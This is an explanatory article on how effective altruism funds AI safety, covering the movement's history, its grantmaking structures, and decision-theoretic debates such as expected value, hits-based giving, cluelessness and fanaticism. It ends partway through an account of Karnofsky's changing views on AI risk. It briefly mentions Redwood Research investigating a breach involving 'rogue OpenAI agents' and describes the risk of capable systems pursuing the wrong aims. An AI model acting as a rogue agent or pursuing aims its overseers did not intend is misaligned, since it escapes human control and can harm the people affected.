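# Effective altruism and the funding of AI safety

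## What effective altruism is and who pays for what

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a social movement. Its members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and act on what they find. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigns to get hens out of cages, and research on pandemics. They were also among the first to fund AI safety research on a significant scale.

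The most careful definition of effective altruism comes from *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. He divides effective altruism into an intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with a fixed amount of resources, and a practical project of using the answers to try to improve the world. By "good" he means, as a first approximation, that lives go well, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

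MacAskill's definition contains no duty to give. Someone who donates a small sum to a carefully chosen charity is practicing effective altruism. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired many early members, differs in holding that a fully ethical life means doing the most good one can. MacAskill reports that in a 2015 survey, 80 percent of the movement's leaders wanted no requirement of sacrifice in the definition. He acknowledges that he designed it partly for its public usefulness, so that people with many different moral views could accept it. The definition therefore reflects what the leaders want the term to mean. Not all members share their view, and more than half of those who answered a 2017 survey thought of effective altruism as a duty.

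Counting everyone equally has large practical consequences because the cost of helping people varies widely between countries. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. In the poorest countries, insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's online introduction. The money needed to save one life in a rich country could therefore save about 180 in the poorest countries.

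Effective altruists compare causes, whereas most charities take their cause as given and ask how to serve it well. The comparison usually rests on how big a problem is (importance), how much extra money would help solve it (tractability) and how little others already spend on it (neglectedness). American pet shelters, for example, receive around $5 billion a year, while advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million, although about 1,400 times as many animals pass through the farms as through the shelters. A donor who thinks this way also asks what difference the gift would make compared with not giving it. This is the gift's counterfactual impact, which may be zero if somebody else would have paid. A related idea is marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do. Once a charity has paid for its best projects, the next dollar usually does less good than the average one.

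MacAskill rejects the view, sometimes held by critics, that "evidence" here means only randomized trials. No trial can measure the probability that humanity will die out in the next two centuries, so effective altruists use theoretical models, forecasts and argument for such questions. Much of the case for funding AI safety depends on this weaker kind of evidence.

### How the movement began

The movement grew out of several small organizations. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose results stand up to close study. Two years later MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to that pledge. In February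 2011 some of the same people in Oxford quietly launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good and is named for roughly the number of hours in a working life.

By the autumn of 2011, the two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff and planned to register as one charity under a shared name. They also needed a word for people like themselves. The term in use at the time was the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder", according to *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014). Seventeen people voted on a name that December. The options included Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network, and Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. The founders meant the Centre to be a legal entity without a public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on. Readers of his account later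 found earlier uses of the phrase, including one from 2003, but the term spread from the Centre's name. The Centre registered as a charity in 2012, and a TED talk by Singer the following year introduced the term to a much wider public.

Nobody leads the movement or speaks for it. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and an online forum and supports local groups, but does not direct them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, called the lack of a leader a good thing, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told" (AFP report in eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Influence is uneven, however. Coefficient Giving is by far the movement's largest grantmaker, and it has funded both the Centre and Giving What We Can.

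### What AI safety is

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Its best-known technical problem is alignment, which means making sure that an AI system pursues what people want, even when it becomes as capable as they are or more so. The problem arises because engineers train a modern system instead of writing its goals into it line by line. They adjust it until it behaves well on the examples they can check, but that does not guarantee it will behave well elsewhere. *Effective altruism in depth* warns that if a system far more capable than people had the wrong aims, humanity might have as little say over its future as chimpanzees have over theirs.

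Much of the daily work is less dramatic. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has worked on AI policy, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that most of the people she knows in the field work on issues such as computer chips, cybersecurity and enforcing export controls, or log AI failures and study how models break.

The usual argument for funding AI safety through philanthropy, even though AI companies are rich, is economic. A company that makes its system more capable gets the reward quickly and keeps most of it, whereas the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. Competition therefore pushes each company to spend too little on safety, as Coefficient Giving (2025) argued in describing the gaps it wants philanthropy to fill. The argument is weaker for failures that a company's own customers would notice, because the company has good reason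 to prevent them and may do so without donations. It is stronger for research that benefits everyone and for independent scrutiny of the companies, which they have little reason to fund.

Effective altruists also argue that AI alignment is neglected. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that a few thousand people work on it, while hundreds of thousands or even millions work to make AI more powerful.

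### Effective altruism, longtermism, rationalism and AI safety

These overlap in people, money and history, but a person can belong to any one of them without belonging to the others. Journalists and politicians often treat them as one thing.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists care especially about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, because such a disaster would affect every later generation as well as this one. Many effective altruists hold this view, and it gave some of them a reason to take up AI as a cause. But a donor can buy bednets because they save children this year, without holding any view about the far future. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about AI if they expect dangerous systems within a decade or two, because those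 systems could harm people who are already alive.

The rationalist community is a network of people who want to reason better and correct their own biases. It began around the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 or 2007, and its main meeting place is now the online forum LessWrong. Members were discussing the dangers of advanced AI before effective altruism had a name. Rao, a blogger who has known the community from its first years, calls it the "EA formation" in *EA Safety* (2026). The label is convenient shorthand for a critic, but it treats rationalists and effective altruists as one group.

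The career of Nate Soares, a rationalist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, shows both the overlap and the difference. He endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism, and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Olvera notes that MacAskill, who led the drafting of that definition, found the book and its arguments disappointing. She describes people who put the chance of extinction above 50% as a loud minority within AI safety.

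People can work in AI safety without holding any particular philosophy. In Olvera's experience, many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no attachment to effective altruism, and she thinks the field is in practice becoming a separate movement. She gives no figures and is a sympathetic insider describing her own circle, but there is other evidence that concern about AI extends well beyond effective altruism. AI experts and many kinds of public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of those most worried about AI are hostile to effective altruism. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

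Still, Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Robinson has an obvious interest in presenting the movement as broad, but the largest commitments support his point about the importance of global health. Three weeks after the interview, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its main donor would give a total of $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programs that GiveWell recommends.

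### From donor to grantee

Much of the movement's money passes from a donor to a grantmaker, whose staff decide where it should go, and then to a grantee, who does the work. The most important such chain begins with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. In 2011 they started a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their wealth.

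At first, Moskovitz and Tuna had no cause in mind. They recall in *Our Story* that most advisers told them to follow their passions, which did not help much. Then Karnofsky told Tuna about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that can be prevented by adding a little iodine to table salt. The couple wondered how many other problems had such cheap remedies, and Good Ventures and GiveWell began to look for them together. In 2014 the partners named their project Open Philanthropy. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

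Good Ventures doesn't need a large grantmaking staff because Coefficient Giving does that work. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* calls this "outsourced foundation staff". According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator picks out a promising person or organization, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, a fuller investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the case for the grant, and senior staff decide whether to give it conditional approval.

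The proposal then goes to a body that can pay, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a public charity that Coefficient Giving set up for the purpose. This body carries out legal checks and may refuse, but the decision of the grantmaker's staff almost always stands. More than 99.5 percent of grants with conditional approval have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

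The donors keep control at a higher level. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* shows that Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and that Moskovitz sits on it. The two donors also set the limits within which the staff choose. Before the renaming, Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and to stop expanding into new causes for the time being. Open Philanthropy announced this in a forum post, *An update from Good Ventures*. Grantees in the areas being dropped stood to lose their funding even if their work was going well.

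Organizations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, are at the end of the funding chain. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). It investigated a breach that involved rogue OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An AI company has little reason to pay for this sort of scrutiny itself.

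Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to attract more donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), outsiders had come to regard Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures and often confused it with better-known organizations. It also made a more substantial change, turning its internal programs, including the one for AI, into funds that other donors can join. By then, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years on Open Philanthropy's advice, but most of it went to global health. Good Ventures still provided most of the AI safety money given on that advice.

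Other donors come to the field by other routes. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists Moskovitz among the current funders, along with employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype.

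## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Grantmakers almost never have enough evidence to know whether a grant will work, especially in AI safety. Effective altruists hold that a funder should make the best decision the available information allows rather than wait for a perfect one. While the funder waits, the money does no good, and a promising researcher may take another job.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

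People can judge a decision by how it turned out or by what the decider knew at the time. Hilary Greaves defines both standards in *Cluelessness* (2016). One act is objectively better than another if its consequences are better. It is subjectively better if its consequences had the higher expected value, given what the agent believed when choosing. By the subjective standard, a doctor who prescribes the drug with the best record has decided well even if the patient turns out to have a rare and fatal allergy.

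A funder has to choose before the outcome is known, so only the subjective standard can guide the choice. Outcomes later show whether the funder's beliefs were accurate. If most of the projects a funder thought 90 percent likely to succeed have failed, the funder was overconfident. Some funders record a forecast with each grant so they can check their accuracy later.

A single success is much weaker evidence that a funding decision was sound. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now a large training program for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) presents this as an early bet that succeeded, and says such funding felt highly speculative at the time. But the example was chosen after the result was known. Judging the decision would require knowing what the grantmakers believed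 in 2019 and what became of the other small grants that looked equally promising.

### Expected value

The usual way to compare uncertain options is to calculate their expected value. The funder lists the possible outcomes of a grant, gives each a value (v) and a probability (p), multiplies each pair and adds up the results:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Karnofsky, who went on from GiveWell to run Open Philanthropy, has compared two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so someone who cares only about expected value is indifferent between them.

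The values in the formula have to be counterfactual. If there is a 60 percent chance that another donor would pay for the first project anyway, the funder's grant prevents only 200 deaths in expectation, plus whatever good the other donor does with the money saved. The values also have to be marginal. A charity that prevented 1,000 deaths with its first $2 million may be able to prevent only 100 with its next $1 million if it has already reached the villages with the most malaria.

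Marginal reasoning requires a funder to keep moving money toward the areas where the next dollar does more good, until it does equal good everywhere. Coefficient Giving says it has historically worked this way, but it also describes a weakness in the approach. Many of its best grants went to organizations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder or helped set them up. A funder who only ranks existing proposals will never find such grants.

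Sometimes the best use of the next dollar is to pay for more information. Suppose that grant A would certainly do 100 units of good, while grant B is equally likely to do 300 units or none. B has the higher expected value, 150, so a funder who must choose now should choose B. If a study could reveal beforehand whether B works, the funder would pick B when it does and A when it doesn't, for an average of 200 units. The study is worth up to 50 units, less its cost and any good lost through the delay. A study that could not change the choice would be worth nothing to this funder.

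### Why a high estimate may deserve little weight

All of this assumes that the numbers are sound. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that donors should not treat a very rough estimate as the expected value just because they believe it is as likely to be too low as too high.

One of his examples came from MacAskill, then known as Will Crouch, who had argued in 2010 for the charity Deworm the World. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life gained. The charity spent about 74 percent of its money on deworming programs, so even if it wasted all the rest, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which was still excellent. MacAskill concluded that donors could recommend the charity without looking into the remaining 26 percent. He had allowed for waste but taken the $3.40 estimate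 at face value.

Karnofsky thought that this way of reasoning failed some common-sense tests. In one example, someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown. He also imagined people who try to control the weather and never check whether they can, because the estimated benefits are so large. If weather control has a 1 percent chance of being worth 10,000 units of good, and the money could otherwise do 1 unit, the expected value of the attempt is 100. A study that revealed whether weather control works would raise the expected value only to 100.99, so the calculation gives almost no reason to pay for one, even though people ought to check huge claims based on thin evidence.

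His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. Review sites do something similar. BeerAdvocate, for example, treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97 and a beer with a hundred of them scored 4.88.

Estimates of a charity's impact have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Let the prior be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. Bayes's rule then gives an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

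Adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

An analyst starts from a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and estimates that one program is worth 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/100, so the adjusted value is (1 + 1) ÷ 1.01, or about 2. A second program has an estimate of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Here the prior and the estimate get equal weight, so the adjusted value is (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3, and the second program ranks higher because its estimate is more precise.

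| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

The formula also shows how further investigation can change a ranking. If four analysts using unrelated methods each estimated 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of 5. The first program's adjusted value would then rise from 2 to about 4.8, above the second's. Karnofsky therefore gave most weight to conclusions supported by several independent arguments, and he later called a version of this habit cluster thinking. One consequence, described in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, is that a funder should hesitate more when the reasoning behind a probability is shaky, even if the probability is the same.

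Karnofsky did not want grantmakers to run this formula on every proposal. A prior requires a comparison group, and he could not say whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. Amodei agreed in the comments that expected value is a fine goal but often a poor method, and compared using it as a method to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

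Toby Ord, one of the commenters, agreed that one should shrink high estimates toward the average, and wrote that Giving What We Can did so informally. But he doubted that the normal distribution suits every case. David Barry, another commenter, showed in the discussion at GiveWell how much the result depends on the prior. He assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5 percent. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Neither side had the evidence to settle which spread is right.

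A donor who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Relying on intuition does not remove the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that a funder who informally compares how promising several groups feel is still choosing the apparent best while uncertain and possibly biased.

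Still, these objections don't refute Karnofsky's central point that how far to trust an estimate depends on how large its error might be. GiveWell soon had a practical reason to insist on this. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes how GiveWell's staff found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Karnofsky defended what he called hits-based giving, under which Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) published, he described a donor who makes ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one goes so well that it makes the whole set worthwhile.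 Venture capitalists invest on the same principle.

Suppose a cautious funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each of which is sure to prevent 500 deaths, for a total of 5,000. A hits-based funder makes ten grants of the same size, each with a 10 percent chance of preventing 8,000 deaths and otherwise no effect. Each of these grants prevents 800 deaths in expectation, so the expected total is 8,000. But if the grants succeed or fail independently, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that all ten fail and the $10 million prevents no deaths. If the grants all depended on one mistaken assumption, they would fail together, and making more of them would not help.

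Karnofsky's evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which by common estimates saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which governments and other donors avoided as too controversial. These cases show that a single grant can have vast effects, but not how often that happens, because he chose them for their success and nobody has counted the comparable grants that failed.

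A hits-based funder has to give up some habits that are sensible elsewhere. Karnofsky would not require strong evidence in advance, deference to expert opinion, or a case that staff could fully justify in writing, since each requirement would have excluded some of the greatest successes. He admitted that such a funder will often look overconfident and ill-informed to outsiders, and may be both. To guard against this, he proposed studying a field deeply, seeking out the best counterarguments, and asking how much harm a misguided project could do.

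This can be reconciled with the 2011 argument, which adjusts for error in the estimate, not for a wide spread of outcomes. A lottery ticket with published odds is very risky, but its expected value is known exactly and needs no adjustment. A grant with a well-founded 10 percent chance of success would likewise keep its full expected value.

In practice, no one publishes the odds that a research grant will succeed. In the portfolio above, the hits-based funder does better than the cautious one only if the true chance of success is above 6.25 percent. If it is 5 percent, the hits-based portfolio is expected to prevent 4,000 deaths, and the cautious funder does better. Ten failures in a row would be only weak evidence of the mistake, since they would happen 35 percent of the time if the chance of success were 10 percent and 60 percent of the time if it were 5 percent.

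The deeper dispute is over the shape of the prior. A bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 makes a project worth 100 practically impossible, because it lies 99 standard deviations above the mean. If the history of philanthropy contains such projects, the right prior has a long tail of rare, enormous successes, and a claim to have found one deserves more credence than the formula gives it. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's 2016 reading of history therefore has a reason to use his 2011 adjustment with a long-tailed prior.

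### Worldview diversification

More evidence can improve an estimate of how many lives a program saves, but it may never settle how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. Open Philanthropy responded by putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews it found plausible. Karnofsky explained this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morals or method, that favors a certain kind of giving.

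How much a donor values chickens can change which charity seems to do the most good. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. For someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the bednets. The ratio falls to 100 for someone who values people 100 times as highly as hens, and to zero for someone who thinks hens have no moral importance.

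Karnofsky argued for spreading a foundation's money across worldviews, whereas a strict maximizer might put it all behind the one with the highest expected value. His case rested largely on diminishing returns. In areas such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. He accepted that a foundation should be neutral about risk. An investor who keeps staking everything on double-or-nothing bets will eventually be ruined, but Karnofsky saw no comparable penalty for a foundation whose grants do no good.

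A footnote to *Worldview diversification* gives an example in which splitting money across worldviews does more good than putting it all behind the best one. A funder has ten equal sums and ten worldviews. One sum does 5X of good under the best worldview and X under each of the other nine, so giving one sum to each does 5X + 9X = 14X. Putting all ten sums behind the best worldview does twice as much good as putting one there, or 10X.

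The result is sensitive to the guess about returns. Concentrating the money would be better if ten times the money did more than 2.8 times as much good, or if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky conceded that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. So anyone who takes the factor of 10,000 literally cannot justify splitting money between bednets and hens by the arithmetic alone.

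He had two ways around this. First, he distrusted explicit calculations, as he had said in 2011, and judged the plausible worldviews to be roughly comparable in expected value, all things considered, even if a formula implied otherwise. Second, he treated worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Each might promise to spend some of any fortune on what the others care about. The one who became rich would lose about half of what the money could have done for their own cause, and the others would gain a great deal.

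Worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among different worldviews, is a hedge against being wrong about values. Karnofsky recommended it only to large funders. He thought it made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such sums do not run into diminishing returns. It does not settle how much each worldview should get. Ten years after his recommendation, Coefficient Giving still reported some budget decisions in which giving more to one worldview meant giving less to another.

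### Cluelessness about the long run

The methods so far depend on a funder being able to predict something useful about the consequences of a grant. The philosopher James Lenman challenged this in 2000. He argued that most of the consequences of any act lie in the distant future and that nobody can foresee them. For example, a doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman concluded that if consequences decide what is right, as consequentialists hold, people have no idea what they ought to do.

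Small acts have equally far-reaching effects. Greaves describes pausing to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different person is born, who does different things and affects who is born later. Greaves rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out. When many independent effects are randomly good or bad, their sum tends to drift away from zero, and its expected size grows with the square root of their number.

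Greaves's solution is to judge actions by what the agent can reasonably expect. Helping an old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. Nobody has more reason to believe one than the other, so the two possibilities are equally probable and cancel out when the two actions are compared. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

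Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when no evidence favors any of them. Philosophers have long known that the unrestricted rule leads to contradictions. For example, dividing the possible colors of an unseen book into red and not red makes red 50 percent likely, while dividing them into ten colors makes it 10 percent likely. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted rule, and that doctors rely on a similar rule whenever they interpret a medical trial. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly argues that the rule has no independent proof, but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

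Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are reasons to think that one act will have systematically better long-run effects, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is bednets. Charity evaluators count the children who survive, but their survival also changes the size of the population for decades. Some argue that the world has too many people, and others that it has too few. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

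One way to describe this state of mind is to give the donor a set of reasonable probability assignments instead of a single one. Whether giving or not giving has the higher expected value depends on which assignment is used. On a permissive rule, an act is acceptable unless some alternative is better under every assignment. Giving and not giving are then both acceptable, so the rule doesn't help the donor choose. On a strict rule, an act is unacceptable if some alternative is better under even one assignment, so neither option is acceptable. Greaves also allows that perhaps a rational person simply settles on one assignment and acts on it.

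Other philosophers disagree with her about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she thinks. Simon Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks it is less serious for near-term giving. He distinguishes causes that work under many conditions, as when smoking causes cancer, from causes that work only because countless other details happen to be in place, as when helping someone across a road leads to a particular child's birth. He argues that calling the helper the cause of everything that child later does is arbitrary.

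Friederich also rejects Greaves's later proposal to escape the problem by choosing projects for their expected effects on the far future. He argues that serious attempts to shape the distant future inherently have hard-to-predict results and tend to backfire. This is a problem for AI safety funders with longtermist aims. A bednet donor who ignores unknown effects can still point to children who survived. But a grant for AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make companies confident enough to release dangerous systems sooner, and funders have reasons to think either could happen. Those who expect dangerous AI within a decade or two have a shorter chain of events to predict, but predicting it is still hard.

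### Fanaticism

When the stakes have no upper limit, expected value reasoning can lead people to act on claims that are almost certainly false. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but as long as its probability is above zero, a large enough number of victims would give paying the higher expected value. In 2011 Karnofsky saw the same pattern in donors who told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

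He thought the adjustment for uncertain estimates solved the problem. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mugger claims a value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so more extravagant threats deserve less attention. The common alternative, assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless, still leaves a value of 0.0001X, which grows without limit as the claim does.

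The solution assumes that the prior is a bell curve and that the likely error grows in step with the claim. Ord objected in the GiveWell discussion that a bell curve is the wrong shape for such cases. If the prior allows for rare, enormous values, the adjusted figure need not shrink as the claim grows.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts the conclusion that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. He defines fanaticism as the view that for any tiny probability and any modest guaranteed value, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. He agrees that this view is counterintuitive but points out that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one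 study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance.

His main strategy is to show what rejecting fanaticism would commit someone to. Most people would give up a certain benefit for a 99 percent chance of one ten times as large. Suppose they would keep making such trades, each multiplying the prize by ten and reducing the chance of winning by 1 percent of its current value. After a thousand trades the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and more trades would reduce it further. Anyone who finds the final gamble worse than the original certainty has to either identify a trade that was a mistake or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

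One can also avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or by holding that additional good counts for less and less as the total approaches a ceiling. Wilkinson argues that both lead to strange results. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper compares a chance of a prize worth 1 followed by ten billion zeros with a very slightly higher chance of a prize worth one ten-millionth. Someone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer the second, unless they let their ranking of gambles change when every prize grows by the same factor. With a ceiling, the value of a new benefit would also depend on how much good the world already contains, so a donor might have to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between two charities today. Other philosophers have since disputed this last argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

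Wilkinson's case is harder to dismiss than the mugger's because Wilkinson stipulates the probabilities. Karnofsky's adjustment corrects unreliable estimates, so it doesn't apply to Wilkinson's example. Real funders always have to estimate the probabilities, so they can turn the mugger away by disputing his numbers. That reply is weaker when careful people have examined the argument for a vast payoff and still take it seriously.

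## Choosing AI risk as a cause

Because no funder can estimate the expected value of every possible project, effective altruists first compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and then look for projects within the most promising ones. Open Philanthropy used these criteria when it made AI risk a priority in 2016, and critics use the same criteria to argue that AI risk no longer qualifies.

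### The three factors as a calculation

80,000 Hours popularized a version of the framework in which the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra dollar. Each factor then has a precise meaning:

- Importance is the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 percent increase in spending would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases spending.

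An invented example shows how much neglectedness can matter. Suppose completely solving a problem does 1,000 units of good, and each doubling of spending solves 2 percent of it, which does 20 units. If the problem already receives $10 million, another $1 million is a 10 percent increase, or about 0.14 of a doubling, and does about 2.75 units of good.

| Existing spending | Increase from an extra $1 million | Share of the problem it solves | Units of good |
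|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 0.275% | 2.75 |
| $100 million | 1% | 0.029% | 0.29 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.03 |

If one problem already receives $1 billion and another receives $10 million, the first would have to be about 95 times as important for the next $1 million to do as much good there as it would for the second.

The example assumes that every doubling of spending achieves the same amount, which may be wrong for a new field. The first few million dollars may achieve little if nobody is trained to do the work. Low spending can also be a warning sign, because other funders may have looked at the problem and found it hopeless or imaginary. A high score for a cause does not make every charity working on it worth funding. Karnofsky held roughly that view of AI risk for several years.

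### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard about the dangers of advanced AI in 2007 and recalled his reaction nine years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He accepted that a very powerful AI system might not share human aims. But the main organization warning about these dangers, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had no impressive endorsements from experts. He took that as a sign that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

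In 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute wanted to develop a theory for giving a superhuman AI goals that were safe for humanity. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI would have a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

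Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the action it had calculated. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too.

Finally, Karnofsky doubted that the Institute was competent, and suggested that withholding money from it would probably help its mission more than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, replied that he generally found the complaints either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. In his post, Karnofsky still called the wider cause of reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

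He began to doubt his explanation for the experts' silence after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions or feared looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation. The resulting report, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found it plausible that AI would be able to do many or even all human cognitive tasks within the century.

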